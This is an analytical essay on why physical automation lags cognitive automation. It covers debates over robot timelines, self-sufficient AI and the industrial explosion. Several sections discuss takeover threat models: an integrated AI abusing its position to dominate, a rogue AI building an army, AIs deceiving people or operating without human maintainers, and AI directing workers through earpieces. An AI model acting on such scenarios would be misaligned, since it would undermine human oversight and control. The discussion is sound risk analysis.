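# The Lag of Physical Automation Behind Cognitive Automation

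## Two kinds of automation and why their order matters

In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. Yates (2026) reported in *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* that Alpöge found the proof "working with Claude", the company's language model. Five months earlier, reporters at a BMW factory in South Carolina watched a humanoid robot take a car part out of a box, put it in a trolley and pull the trolley across the floor. A BMW vice president told them that such robots were "still slower than humans" but "advancing fast", according to The Star's *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (2026).

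Cognitive automation means AI doing work that can be done entirely on a computer, such as coding, analysis, administration and research planning. Physical automation means machines doing work that moves or changes matter, such as assembly, construction, mining, repair and transport. Surgery is physical work by this definition, even though it takes more thought than data entry, which is cognitive work. Most jobs include both kinds, so AI could take over an electrician's invoicing years before machines take over the wiring.

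Physical automation currently lags behind cognitive automation. If the lag lasts, AI might surpass human experts and run offices while people still run factories, and it is unclear which side would then have more power.

### Capability and integration

Capability is what an AI system can do when it is given a task and the tools to do it. Integration is how far AI is built into an activity, and it is deep when the activity would stop or shrink sharply without AI. One test is to imagine switching the system off on Monday and ask what would not get done by Friday.

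Capability and integration can each exist without the other. People's Daily Online's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that in one trial at a large Chinese electronics manufacturer, a robot called the G2 completed 2,283 tasks over eight hours without an error, by its maker's count. That is capability, but it would become integration only if the factory came to rely on the robot. After a single trial, a manager could put a worker back at the station and lose very little. The Riemann proof also shows capability without integration. It runs to 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language for computer-checked mathematics. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct within about a day, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), but it has not changed how any bank or tax office runs.

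Industry often integrates machines that have little capability. The Star reported that autonomous carts have largely replaced forklifts for moving materials around Hyundai's factory in Georgia. The carts can do almost nothing else, but the assembly line would soon run short of parts if they stopped. Warehouses use similar machines, such as Boston Dynamics' Stretch, which does little besides unload boxes. By the company's figures, the Stretch fleet unloads about 800,000 cases a week (Robotics & Automation News, *Boston Dynamics says its Stretch robots have autonomously unloaded 50 million boxes*, 2026).

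The distinction between capability and integration matters because they advance at different speeds. A new model can raise capability on the day it is released. Integration takes longer because it depends on purchasing, retraining, insurance and law. On a factory floor, dust, glare, worn components and machines that lack common interfaces also slow it.

### Moravec's paradox

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, described this lag in his 1988 book *Mind Children*. He wrote that computers could fairly easily reach adult level on intelligence tests or at checkers, but that it was "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and mobility. This is known as Moravec's paradox. Machines can easily do some work that is hard for people, but perception and movement are hard to automate.

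The remark came from laboratory experience. Moravec recounts in *The Universal Robot* that in the early 1970s, AI groups at MIT and Stanford attached television cameras and robot arms to computers that already ran reasoning programs. The reasoning programs did their jobs about as well and as fast as college freshmen. The best robot programs took hours to find and pick up a few blocks on a table and often failed completely, a performance Moravec considered much worse than a six-month-old's. The disparity remained when Moravec wrote, by which time Carnegie Mellon had two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level.

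Moravec's explanation is evolutionary. Natural selection has been improving the sensory and motor parts of the brain for about a billion years, so they are extremely good at tasks like catching a ball or crossing a cluttered room. Abstract reasoning is perhaps less than 100,000 years old. Moravec called it "the thinnest veneer of human thought" and suspected that it is not intrinsically difficult and only seems so because people are still bad at it. On this account, the difficulty of copying a skill should rise roughly with how long the skill has been evolving. The account also explains why the result seems paradoxical, since people use their oldest skills unconsciously and without effort, and so underestimate what those skills involve.

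Others made the same point around the same time or soon after. Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI research, stressed that people are least aware of what their minds do best. The roboticist Rodney Brooks observed that early researchers had equated intelligence with whatever highly educated scientists found hard, such as chess and symbolic integration, and had left out what any four-year-old can do. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in 1994 that the main lesson of 35 years of AI research was that the hard problems are easy and the easy problems are hard.

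In garment factories today, sewing workers separate two pieces of cloth without thinking about it. Robots from Aitu, a Chinese sewing-technology company, manage it 97% of the time by its own figures, and only for a single product category and fabric type. Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told People's Daily Online that handling fabric is like picking up tofu, because too much force deforms it and too little fails to lift it. A robot that has learned to handle one material may struggle with another.

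There are reasons to expect cognitive automation first besides Moravec's paradox, which critics doubt predicts anything. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), which the research organisation Forethought published and describes as a rough research note, gives several. Cognitive tasks leave documents, meeting notes and possibly screen recordings for AI to learn from, whereas data on physical tasks is expensive to gather. Purely virtual work avoids many real-world frictions. Some very important fields, especially AI research, involve a narrower range of tasks. Finally, a company that has trained a powerful AI system can run millions of copies in parallel, but manufacturing millions of humanoid robots will take years even after someone perfects the design. This last reason would hold even if Moravec's paradox did not, because it depends on manufacturing speed rather than robots' skill.

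### Three dates and their possible orders

How much the lag matters depends on what else happens before physical automation catches up. Three dates are relevant: when AI reaches superhuman capability, meaning it outperforms the best human experts across most cognitive work; when it is deeply integrated into digital and administrative work; and when it is deeply integrated into physical production. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would not be enough to mark the first date, because it is a superhuman feat in only one field. The three dates can fall in six different orders, and the resulting worlds would differ considerably.

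Suppose AI is integrated into digital work first, then becomes superhuman, and is integrated into physical production last. When it overtakes the best experts, ministries, banks, insurers and software firms can already no longer operate without earlier models, but people still drive the lorries, repair the substations and mine the ore. This combination of deep integration in digital work and shallow integration in physical production is called uneven integration. Organisations that already depend on AI could install the superhuman system as an update, because they have already been through the years of procurement and retraining. The system would still depend on human workers for its chips, electricity and cooling.

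If both kinds of integration come before superhuman capability, societies will have handed offices and factories to systems that are competent but not brilliant. When a superhuman successor arrived, robots would already be working in the mines and chip plants, so the system and its owner would need little from other people. This order is possible only if robotics advances quickly or AI research stalls for a long time just short of superhuman capability.

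Capability could also arrive so fast that neither cognitive nor physical automation is deeply integrated into the economy. A laboratory would then have a system that outthinks any expert, while the economy still worked much as it did the year before. Hospitals and tax offices could lose access to AI with only minor disruption, so people could refuse the system's demands without much harm. The system's owner would hold mostly ideas (designs, code, plans, arguments), which other people would have to carry out. But institutions would have had no practice at supervising weaker systems, and the gap in intelligence might be very wide before anyone reacted to it. Integration would come afterwards, probably in offices before factories, for the reasons that Forethought gives.

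The hardest order to picture is physical integration ahead of digital. Single industries offer a partial precedent, since carmakers used fixed robots to weld body frames for decades before offices used language models. For a whole economy to follow this order, something would have to hold back office automation but not robots, perhaps laws that require a human signature on every decision. An AI company in that world could empty the shops, but it would not see the accounts or draft the orders.

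Each of these dates stands for a gradual process, because integration deepens office by office and workstation by workstation, and at different rates in different countries. Lou expects factories to spend 2026 to 2028 proving that humanoid robots work in individual processes, and coordinated deployment across several tasks to start scaling between 2028 and 2030. The length of the interval matters as well as the order. If physical integration trails superhuman capability by six months, a strike by electricians is only a nuisance to the AI's owner, but if it trails by thirty years, electricians have considerable power.

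AI could become deeply integrated in physical production without any robots. Forethought expects a stage of AI-directed human labour, in which people do physical work under detailed, real-time instruction from AI. Workers might wear phones with cameras and microphones, through which AI would monitor and advise each of them while adjusting the plan for the whole site. Forethought's rough guess is that physical output could rise about tenfold, with a factor of two from more productive workers, three from better-run organisations, and two from office workers who move into manual jobs. Most of that gain would disappear if the AI were switched off, so the integration is deep by the Monday-morning test, even though people still do the physical work. Anyone who tracks the lag by counting robots would miss this change. It would also be harder to say who depends on whom, because the AI would need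 workers to carry out its plans and the workers would need its instructions.

### Leverage and decisive strategic advantage

Leverage is the power to get one's way because the other side loses more if cooperation ends. For example, a company whose AI handles a country's tax collection and pension payments has leverage over the government. If the company withdraws, it loses a contract, while the government cannot pay pensions next week. This leverage lasts only until the government can find a substitute. The government also has leverage if the company's data centres are in the same country and rely on its grid and technicians. The outcome then depends on which side can hold out longer.

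A decisive strategic advantage is a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others despite their resistance. Leverage, by contrast, depends on the other side giving in, and a government can still refuse if it is willing to accept the consequences. Forethought describes one way a country might gain a decisive strategic advantage. If robots that build more robots multiply quickly, the nation that leads in AI and robotics could soon hold a decisive economic and military advantage over the rest of the world.

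How much cleverer than everyone else an AI or its owner would have to be to reach either position depends heavily on where the AI starts. An outsider has to break into systems, raise money, win over or deceive people and acquire equipment, against institutions that function well without it. An AI that already runs those institutions moves the money, reads the files and drafts the orders as part of its ordinary duties, so it mostly needs the willingness to abuse its position rather than great skill.

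In a crude model, the actor prevails if *e* + *p* > *r*, where *e* is its edge in intelligence, *p* is the power that comes with its position, and *r* is the resistance that everyone else can muster. It therefore needs an edge above *r* − *p*. Integration raises *p*, and it also lowers *r* because the people who would resist plan and communicate through the very systems they want to resist. With invented numbers, an outsider with *p* = 2 that faces *r* = 10 needs an edge above 8. If integration raises *p* to 6 and cuts *r* to 8, an edge above 2 is enough. Nobody has measured these quantities, and there is no reason to think that they simply add, but the direction of the effect seems hard to dispute.

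The size of the gain in position is much easier to dispute. The argument treats the integrated systems as one actor. If an economy runs on dozens of models from competing firms, the power that comes from position is split among them, and each rival may add to the resistance the others face. Safeguards also limit that power. A payment system that logs every transfer and waits for a human countersignature gives its operator far less power than one that does neither. An AI acting for itself rather than for its owner would also have to overcome the owner. Under uneven integration, the gain in position is entirely in the offices. People who still run the power stations, ports and repair shops can resist without going through the AI, although they may depend on it for their wages and spare parts.

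Three views of the lag differ over how long it will last and how much it matters. The first is that robots will trail for decades and people will keep their leverage, because the AI economy will still need their physical labour. The second is that sufficiently capable AI will solve robotics and organise the building of factories, closing the gap within years. The third is that the gap hardly matters, because whoever controls digital work can get people to do the physical work. One objection to all three is that nobody can predict the order in which abilities will be automated. The objection has some historical support, since many early AI researchers, having written programs that did algebra and played checkers, wrongly expected vision and common sense to follow soon.

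## The view that robots will lag for decades and people keep their leverage

Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who writes the newsletter Understanding AI, has reported on self-driving cars and sidewalk delivery robots for years, which convinced him that such things "always take longer than you think they will". He expects enough progress in AI over the next decade that people should already take the prospect of smarter-than-human systems seriously, but he doubts that robots will soon take over the physical work of running factories, digging mines and maintaining cables.

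In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?* (2026), Cotra and Lee debated when AI would become self-sufficient. The term is Ajeya Cotra's. She is a researcher at METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. *Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) defines it as a population of AIs that could survive, reproduce and grow indefinitely without humans. If a plague killed everyone, these AIs would have to keep the power plants running, mine quartz, turn it into silicon and etch the silicon into chips.

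Lee put the chance of self-sufficiency within 20 years at less than 10%. His median was 50 years, and he gave a 10 to 20% chance that it never happens. Cotra thinks it more likely than not within 10 years. Self-sufficiency is a very demanding milestone, though, so robots could fill most factories much sooner even if it takes 50 years.

### Repairs, prototypes and know-how

Lee, partly following Rodney Brooks, thinks that today's humanoid robots have worse hands and balance than people. He also worries about energy use, reliability and repair costs. A prototype might cost a million dollars, run for an hour or two on a charge and need fixing after a few days, whereas a human body can work for 10 to 30 years in all sorts of conditions. Once mass production starts, the price of a robot should fall along a fairly predictable curve. Lee sees no such curve for durability, and a robot that goes back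 to the factory every week with a worn elbow motor will not cover its costs.

The repair work grows with the number of robots. If 100 million robots each failed once a week, they would need about 14 million repairs a day. At ten repairs per mechanic per day, that would take about 1.4 million mechanics. Robots could do some of the repairs, but those robots would need repairs too.

Materials may be part of the difficulty. Lee knows of no conventional manufacturing process that produces anything that heals like a cut finger. He compares the human body to a bird. Aircraft outperform birds in some respects, but nobody is close to building a machine that can land on a branch and is as energy-efficient as a bird. This is why he considers "never" possible, though he does not insist on it. He thinks enough smart AI would probably find a solution, but it might need a different kind of technology that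 takes decades to develop.

Even with a humanoid prototype that matched people, Lee would expect another 10 to 20 years before the world had 100 million or a billion cheap, easily repaired robots. That is quite fast, since growing from 10,000 robots to 100 million takes just over 13 doublings, or one every 9 to 18 months. Scaling therefore accounts for less than half of Lee's 50 years, and most of the rest must be the wait for a good enough prototype. Someone who expects that prototype soon could agree with Lee about scaling and still predict a much earlier date.

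Lee's favourite example is the delivery robot made by the company Starship, a simple box on wheels that carries lunch at four miles an hour. Six years before the debate, he went to see the robots at George Mason University in Virginia. They worked well, and he wrote that they seemed to be on the verge of appearing everywhere. Starship has grown a lot since then, but its robots are still not everywhere. Lee cannot say exactly why. He doubts that the hardware needed any major breakthrough, and he suspects that maintenance costs and thin profit margins are the cause.

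Later news about delivery robots is mixed. King (2026) reported in *Delivery Robots Abandon College Campuses Like A Failed Military Occupation* that Starship is giving up its business on more than 60 campuses and moving its 1,200 robots to cities. Starship Technologies (2026) presented this as a shift towards grocery chains and hot food. ARLnow's *Delivery robots' presence expands in Arlington amid regionwide shift* (2026) reports that fleets have been spreading around Washington, D.C. Avride added robots in Arlington within three months of starting there but would not disclose how many.

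Self-driving cars have taken longer still. In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, Brooks recalls a 1987 talk about a car that drove itself on a freeway outside Munich. He first rode in a forerunner of the Waymo robotaxi in 2012. By November 2026, Waymo, the clear leader in the United States, had 4,488 driverless vehicles. The figure comes from the company's recall of all of them after some entered closed freeway lanes and failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers 2026, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*). California had barred the cars from its freeways days before the recalls (Sinkewicz 2026, *Waymo issues double safety recall days after California bans robotaxis from freeways*).

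Yet Waymo shows that growth can be quick once it starts. Its paid rides doubled in less than a year to 500,000 a week, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Has Doubled Its Weekly Ridership In Under A Year*. Reaching the point where doubling could begin was slow, and Lee thinks nobody can forecast that stage. By his account, Waymo's software handled 99% of cases correctly ten years ago, and people tried to extrapolate to 99.99%. That meant cutting failures a hundredfold, and predicting how long it would take proved very hard.

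Brooks concludes from cases like these that software typically takes 20 years or more to spread widely, that hardware takes even longer, and that technologies which reshaped the world economy did so only after more than 50 years of large-scale use. His estimates support Lee's dates better than they support a wide gap between cognitive and physical automation. If offices also need 20 years to absorb new software, cognitive automation will be slow too, and the gap will be shorter than Lee's 50 years suggests.

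Lee's remaining obstacle is tacit knowledge, the know-how that workers have but never write down. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the chip plants. Thousands of people in Taiwan know things like which settings a particular machine needs to avoid a particular fault. Lee admits that he does not know the industry well enough to hold a strong view. Unlike physical obstacles such as worn elbow motors, this one is a lack of information, so an AI without hands might overcome it by watching the technicians at work or experimenting as they once did.

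### The last 1%

Lee expects humanoids to be a poor buy for most tasks because there is usually a simpler robot that is cheaper, more durable and easier to repair. The simpler robot can do 90% of the task if a person sets a box of parts beside it. He expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of a job, hire someone to do the rest and then expand the whole system. People and robots would then remain complements, so more robots can mean more work for the people who load, unload and fix them.

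If a passenger leaves a Waymo car's door ajar, for example, the car cannot continue until somebody shuts it. Euronews (2026) reported that the company was testing a system in Atlanta to alert nearby food-delivery drivers. In Los Angeles, users of a towing app have earned as much as $24 for closing a door, according to Fortune (2026). Waymo expects its future vehicles to close their own doors, so this job will probably disappear.

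Other jobs may be harder to eliminate through better design. Brooks says Waymo also uses agents who talk to passengers and remote staff who can tell a car to ignore a traffic light that has lost power. He counts at least three people in every robot food delivery, but one is the customer, who would also have to take the food from a human courier. Not all robots need remote staff. Brooks's own company, Robust AI, has robots in warehouses and factories across North America that run without remote operators, although workers on site can grab a robot and redirect it.

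If robots cannot do one per cent of the work, that work can still require far more than one per cent of the people, because it is scattered. Lee mentions mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fibre-optic cables, and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. If a mine in Chile supplies something essential, somebody has to be there, ready to do what the robots cannot.

Suppose that 100,000 sites each need a person for five minutes in every eight-hour shift, which is about 1% of the time. The work adds up to about 1,000 full shifts. But if the sites are hours apart and the machines stand idle until help arrives, each site needs its own attendant, for a total of 100,000 people. Sharing workers is easier in a city, where one courier can shut the doors of many cars, than among remote mines.

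Cotra asked whether a thousand people working under AI direction might be enough to sustain an AI population. Lee thought it would take tens of millions, but later said he did not know whether the number was in the millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions. He was reasoning from examples, without a calculation. The answer depends on how much of today's economy AI would need, since data centres don't need most of what people buy. But Clara Collier, who moderated the debate, found it hard to separate the chips and energy that support AI from everything else that goes into making them.

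Lee also said his view could change depending on how many humanoid robots companies make, what they can do, and especially what they cost to buy and repair. He thinks cheap, reliable humanoids could do most tasks even with clumsy hands, perhaps after people redesigned machines with bigger knobs. If robotics advanced rapidly but there were few humanoids, he would take that as a sign that people still had an essential role.

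### From lag to leverage

Lee draws the political conclusion in Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing*, a review of a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone. The book often uses chess as a model, but Lee objects that chess players start with equal resources, so a small difference in intelligence can decide the game. He argues that a rogue AI would start with a "massive material disadvantage" against governments and large corporations. Enrico Fermi and Alan Turing helped the Allies win the Second World War, but Roosevelt and Churchill kept the power because enriching uranium and intercepting messages took a government's resources.

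In an earlier exchange with readers of Understanding AI, Lee imagined a hostile AI with a trillion dollars and the equivalent of a million virtual workers, and still could not see how it would build an army. A large factory would need a permit, local officials would want to meet the chief executive, and the staff would work out that they were making killer robots. A deserted island would need ports and airports first. Lee conceded that people would be in trouble if they put AI in charge of everything and it turned against them. He proposes keeping AI away from weapons and key infrastructure, so his confidence depends partly on a choice that people have yet to make.

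Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who writes about AI, makes an economic version of the argument. Patel expects AIs to eventually outcompete people completely, but thinks that people start with a lot of leverage. People own the computing power and the capital, can do the physical work that the first advanced AIs will struggle with, and have the money to buy what AIs produce. AI-run companies could in theory build their own civilisation in the desert, but they would grow faster by leasing car factories and buying electricity from people. An AI that left the human economy would therefore fall behind those that stayed, as long as human rules were not too onerous.

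Patel's argument can work with a much shorter lag than Lee's, because people would need their advantage only long enough to bind AIs into existing laws, contracts and property rights. However, a slow robot industry directly protects only one of the assets on Patel's list, physical labour. People own computing power and capital only as long as courts, banks and registries enforce their claims, and those institutions depend on office work, which AI is likely to automate first.

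Others have argued that AI's dependence on physical industry would help keep people safe. The blogger dnhkng calls this dependence a "silicon leash". Advanced chips require lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes, with parts from more than 5,000 suppliers. The plants that use those machines cost $20 billion to $40 billion each and take three to five years to build. A superintelligence would need all of this to keep running, so on this account neither it nor humanity could safely turn on the other.

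Michael Vermeer, a scientist at the research organisation RAND, considered only whether AI could cause human extinction, in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* and in a longer RAND study. According to The Sociable's summary of the study, an AI would need to have human extinction as a goal, gain control of key physical systems, persuade or deceive people, and survive without human maintainers. Vermeer concluded that its plan would fail if any of the four were missing, according to ConsumerAffairs' *RAND Scientist*. If so, the lag would be enough to prevent extinction for as long as it lasted. But the Existential Risk Observatory, a group that works on such risks, replied that an AI would not need to act quickly once people had lost control. It could presumably use the time to build the robots it lacked.

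People keep their leverage only if the lag outlasts the arrival of superhuman AI, which means that such AI must not be able to shorten it much. Lee's evidence comes from robots that human engineers designed and human managers deployed, so it is weak evidence about how fast far better engineers could go. Lee answers that even a brilliant engineer has to run real-world experiments, which are slow and often go wrong.

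An AI's dependence on people must also turn into bargaining power for them. Tens of millions of miners, loggers and technicians have leverage over an AI only if enough of them can and do refuse to work. Lee thinks AI could run a whole society through people wearing cameras and earpieces a decade or more before robots could replace those people at a reasonable cost. He does not think people would put up with it, but he adds, "I hope they wouldn't." If they did, because the pay was good or they were afraid, the AI would get its way while still depending on millions of people.

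## The view that capable AI will close the gap within years

People who expect the gap to close quickly mostly agree with Lee that robots are behind and will stay behind for a while. They disagree with him about what happens once AI can do the work of the engineers and managers who develop robots. Lee infers the future pace of robotics from its past pace. They think progress was slow because good engineering and control software were scarce, and that capable AI would end that scarcity.

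### Why physical growth starts later and runs slower

In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar expect an industrial explosion, in which physical output grows faster and faster once robots and automated factories can build more of themselves. They think it will begin only after AI has started to speed up AI research, because of scarce data on physical tasks and real-world friction. They also expect it to be slower at first.

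One reason is that robots improve more slowly than AI. The computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips doubles about every two years, and AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less. Together, these trends produce at least a 64-fold gain over four years. Davidson and Hadshar think robot technology doubles in efficiency perhaps every one to four years, which would mean a 2-fold to 16-fold gain over the same period. The robot estimate is rough, and at its fast end robots improve about as quickly as AI algorithms.

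The other reason is that building a new factory takes one to two years, far longer than copying an AI model. A round of AI improving AI might therefore take months, while a round of robots building factories that build robots would take years. Construction times are well known, so this part of the argument involves little extrapolation.

Self-improvement in physical industry could be powerful even if it starts slowly. In Forethought's podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill argue that the case for self-improvement is stronger for physical industry than for software. One reason is that AI research needs new ideas, which may become harder to find, whereas automated industry can grow by building more factories to the same design.

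### What moves the economy from one stage to the next

Forethought divides the explosion into three stages. AI-directed human labour comes first because it needs only better AI, which can instruct workers through the phones they already carry. This stage is limited because people can work only so fast, even with perfect instructions, and can't be manufactured. Once firms reach that limit, further demand for physical work becomes demand for robots.

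Autonomous robot factories then take over gradually. AI already directs production by this point, and people do a smaller share of the physical work as robots improve. They keep the tasks at which they have the greatest advantage, until robots outdo the best manual workers at everything. Davidson and Hadshar imagine factories that make parts for machines that make parts for other machines. Together, the factories can reproduce the whole network, so no single robot has to be able to copy itself. Many early robots may be humanoid, because most equipment suits human workers, but designers could abandon the humanoid form later.

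Eventually robot factories would reach a limit on how fast large objects can be built. Small things are quicker to build. Bacteria, for example, multiply faster than larger organisms, partly because they have more surface relative to their volume through which to absorb material. Davidson and Hadshar therefore expect machines to shrink until the economy reaches nanotechnology, by which they mean very small machines that can build a very wide range of structures.

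The evidence is weaker for each successive stage. Economists have measured how far the best workers and firms outperform average ones, so there is room for AI direction to help, but this does not show that it would close the gap. Robot factories would extend existing automation to many tasks that machines cannot yet do. Bacteria show that microscopic systems can copy themselves, but not that nanotechnology could build large products such as lorries to order.

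The stages might also come in a different order. In her debate with Lee, Cotra suggested that AI might skip large robots. Superintelligent systems in a data centre could direct people and robots in laboratory research that led to small, self-replicating, partly biological machines. She finds it hard to give this a very low probability. Neither Lee's worries about elbow motors nor the evidence of progress in robotics would apply to such machines.

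### From remote work to robots

Robot factories also need something to control the robots. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, argues in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would provide this control. AGI here means AI that can do the work humans do at a competitive cost. Binder writes that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, so only the machinery would be missing. Remote jobs include mechanical engineering and animation, and doing all of them takes real-time control, spatial reasoning, physical prediction and the ability to keep learning.

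Most remote work doesn't require fast reactions, though. A programmer or a tax adviser can think for a minute before each step. An AI that took two seconds over each decision might do either job very well, but it would be too slow to catch a cup knocked off a table, which hits the floor in about 0.4 seconds.

Binder's argument therefore depends on what "every remote job" includes. Taken literally, the phrase includes flying a drone, steering an undersea vehicle and operating on a patient through a surgical robot. An AI that did these jobs as well as people do could operate machinery, so the claim is close to true by definition, but it does not indicate how long AI will take to master those jobs. If the phrase covers only the coding, analysis and administration that AI is taking over now, the conclusion does not follow, since, as Binder notes, AI now produces original proofs on long-standing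 open problems in mathematics, while sewing robots still have trouble with a new fabric.

An AI too slow to move a robot arm itself might build a fast controller to do it. Binder notes that language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Separately, engineers train systems on recordings of people operating machines remotely, and these systems can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes with ordinary cameras and simple grippers. A brilliant but slow AI could perhaps improve that training a great deal, but it would still need data from real machines, which Forethought considers expensive.

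Binder does not think hardware is the bottleneck. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they could not see or think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. People have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s. Amputees farm and weld with split hooks, which have two rigid fingers worked by a cable and no sense of touch.

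These are real cases of skilled work with crude hands, and they count against Lee's worry about dexterity. They are not conclusive, because an amputee often has a second hand and can feel the pull of the hook through the arm. They also provide little evidence about durability. Binder supposes that a $30,000 robot could work around the clock in place of a worker who costs $30 an hour, and so pay for itself in six weeks. At that rate, a week of robot work is worth about $5,000. Lee's robot with the worn elbow would still be worth running if its weekly repairs cost a few hundred dollars, but not if they cost $6,000.

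Even if AGI arrived today, the factories to build the robots would not exist. Binder modelled the build-out with US government tables of what each industry buys from the others, assuming no new technology and no runaway improvement in AI. In his model, robot production rises from almost nothing to tens of millions of units within a few years. Electricity generation takes about four years to double, and total output takes several years. The economy does not approach the pace he calculates for full automation, with output doubling roughly every year, until later.

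In the meantime, investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers. Prices of physical goods would rise, and Binder thinks more people might take factory jobs while the boom lasted. So even on the view that robots will soon take over physical work, manual workers could be in great demand for several years after AGI.

Binder calls a few years of delay from slow adoption "a rounding error" compared with the uncertainty over whether AGI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for dating the industrial explosion, but less so for working out who has leverage between the arrival of AGI and the arrival of enough robots, because those few years may make up most of that period.

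Binder also has an answer to Lee's last 1%. If people still had to do one task in 20, workers who had lost the other 19 could switch to it, and production could grow 20-fold before it needed more people. He expects that somebody will probably have automated the remaining tasks by then. The arithmetic holds if those tasks take a twentieth of the labour and workers can get to them. If thousands of distant mines each need an attendant who mostly waits, the supply of people runs out much sooner.

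### Cotra's milestones

Cotra approaches the question by imagining that people vanish from one sector of the economy. In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, she points out that if nobody could do farm work, tractors and combine harvesters would just sit there and output would fall by 100%. The same is true of every other major sector today. She defines three milestones by how this changes:

- **Adequacy** is the first time that the machines can produce anything at all without people. Output might still collapse, but not to zero.
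- **Parity** is the first time that removing the AI would slow a sector down more than removing all the people would. People may still be better at many important tasks.
- **Supremacy** is the first time that removing the people would raise productivity. Chess has reached this point, since a person who works with a chess computer only adds cost.

The losses from removing people and from removing machines need not add up to 100%. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without machinery, but they would fall to zero without people, so machines are still not adequate at farming.

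Cotra applies the milestones to AI research and to AI production, which covers chips, chip plants, the equipment inside them, power stations and everything else AI needs to run. She thinks AI is not yet adequate for research. She expects that if agents replaced all the human researchers, they would get stuck and progress would stop within weeks. She is not certain, because tens of thousands of agents might eventually advance the field a little while producing a lot of terrible code. Anyone is unlikely to find out, since no company would hand over its research when AI could only just manage it.

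In 2026 Cotra's *Planned Obsolescence* put adequacy in AI research within the next couple of years and parity perhaps a couple of years after that. AI companies would then have the equivalent of millions of researchers instead of thousands, which Cotra thinks could bring supremacy within another year. *ESNI Tasks Unlock AI's Iterative Superpowers*, a summary of another forecaster's views, gives Cotra's date for research parity as early 2030. The other forecaster's median is early 2031 for research parity and late 2034, a little under four years later, for parity in "AI Stack + Conflict", which seems to mean the AI supply chain plus warfare.

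Cotra expects automated research to produce AI systems that learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need. These skills would include operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making chips. Automating AI production would then mainly require installing AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control. If she is right, the shortage of physical data would no longer matter much. But this is an extrapolation about systems that do not exist, and her prediction of a short lag depends almost entirely on it.

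Self-sufficient AI is close to adequacy in AI production. She wrote in Planned Obsolescence in January 2026 that it might exist within five years and more likely than not would exist within ten, or by early 2036. Combined with a date of early 2030 for research parity, this suggests a lag of roughly six years or less.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra defended these odds by arguing that humanoid robots are not very useful today mainly because of their brains rather than their bodies. She thinks the same was true of self-driving cars. Companies already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoids a year, so an AI that could control them well could be deployed in existing robots from the start. She also expects companies to automate physical and digital work in parallel. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time because they were trained on a very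 broad range of text, and she expects broad training to have the same effect for physical tasks.

She had two replies to Lee's point about the know-how of Taiwanese chip workers. The first was that training AI on those workers' tasks would be profitable, because AI companies are already straining the capacity of TSMC, the Taiwanese firm that makes their chips. The second was that a sufficiently intelligent AI could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error. This second reply depends on AI that learns quickly, which is still only a forecast.

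Self-sufficiency requires integration as well as capability. AI that could run a power station is not self-sufficient while people still run them all. Cotra doubts that regulation, culture or physical bottlenecks would delay adoption within the AI industry by more than a couple of years. In Planned Obsolescence she argues that the industry is keen on new technology and not heavily regulated, and that AI companies could take over parts of the supply chain that automated too slowly. Her argument fits AI laboratories and chip designers much better than power grids and mines, which need permits and where mistakes can kill people.

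Cotra said she would push back her dates for the robot path if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next couple of years. She would like to know whether $100 million could buy one excellent robot hand, because that would show whether the obstacle is cost or a lack of knowledge. She would also like someone to map the whole AI supply chain and count the people it needs. She guesses that today's AI population depends on tens of millions of people, and that number should soon start to fall if her dates are right.

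### Car factories that build robots

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the AI Futures Project, expects an even shorter lag. In a September 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he described how superintelligent AI, meaning AI much better than the best human at every cognitive task, could create a robot economy within months.

Kokotajlo thinks that learning to use robots would be the quick part. He imagines superintelligences in a data centre steering the arms of prototypes like Tesla's Optimus through one weld or screw after another. He expects them to learn fast because a superintelligence, by definition, would need no more data than a person does. As with "every remote job", the conclusion depends largely on the definition. He also uses Lee's comparison with birds, but concludes from it only that people may keep a few niche advantages for a time.

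Making enough robots would be the harder part. Kokotajlo told Rodriguez that a company with superintelligence would probably buy car factories, or partner with their owners, and convert them to make robots. Robots and cars probably use similar components and materials. The factories would make mining robots, construction robots, autonomous vehicles and machine tools as well as humanoids, and these machines would help build more factories. At first the company would pay millions of people to do the building under AI direction.

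*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) is a fictional scenario that dates such a sequence. Superintelligence arrives in December 2027. During 2028 the United States and China set up special economic zones, where AI plans everything and governments waive the usual rules. Huge salaries attract many workers who have lost their jobs to AI. By the end of the year, the zones produce a million robots a month. If production then doubled every year, the world would have Lee's 100 million robots in about three more years, whereas Lee allows 10 to 20 years from a good prototype.

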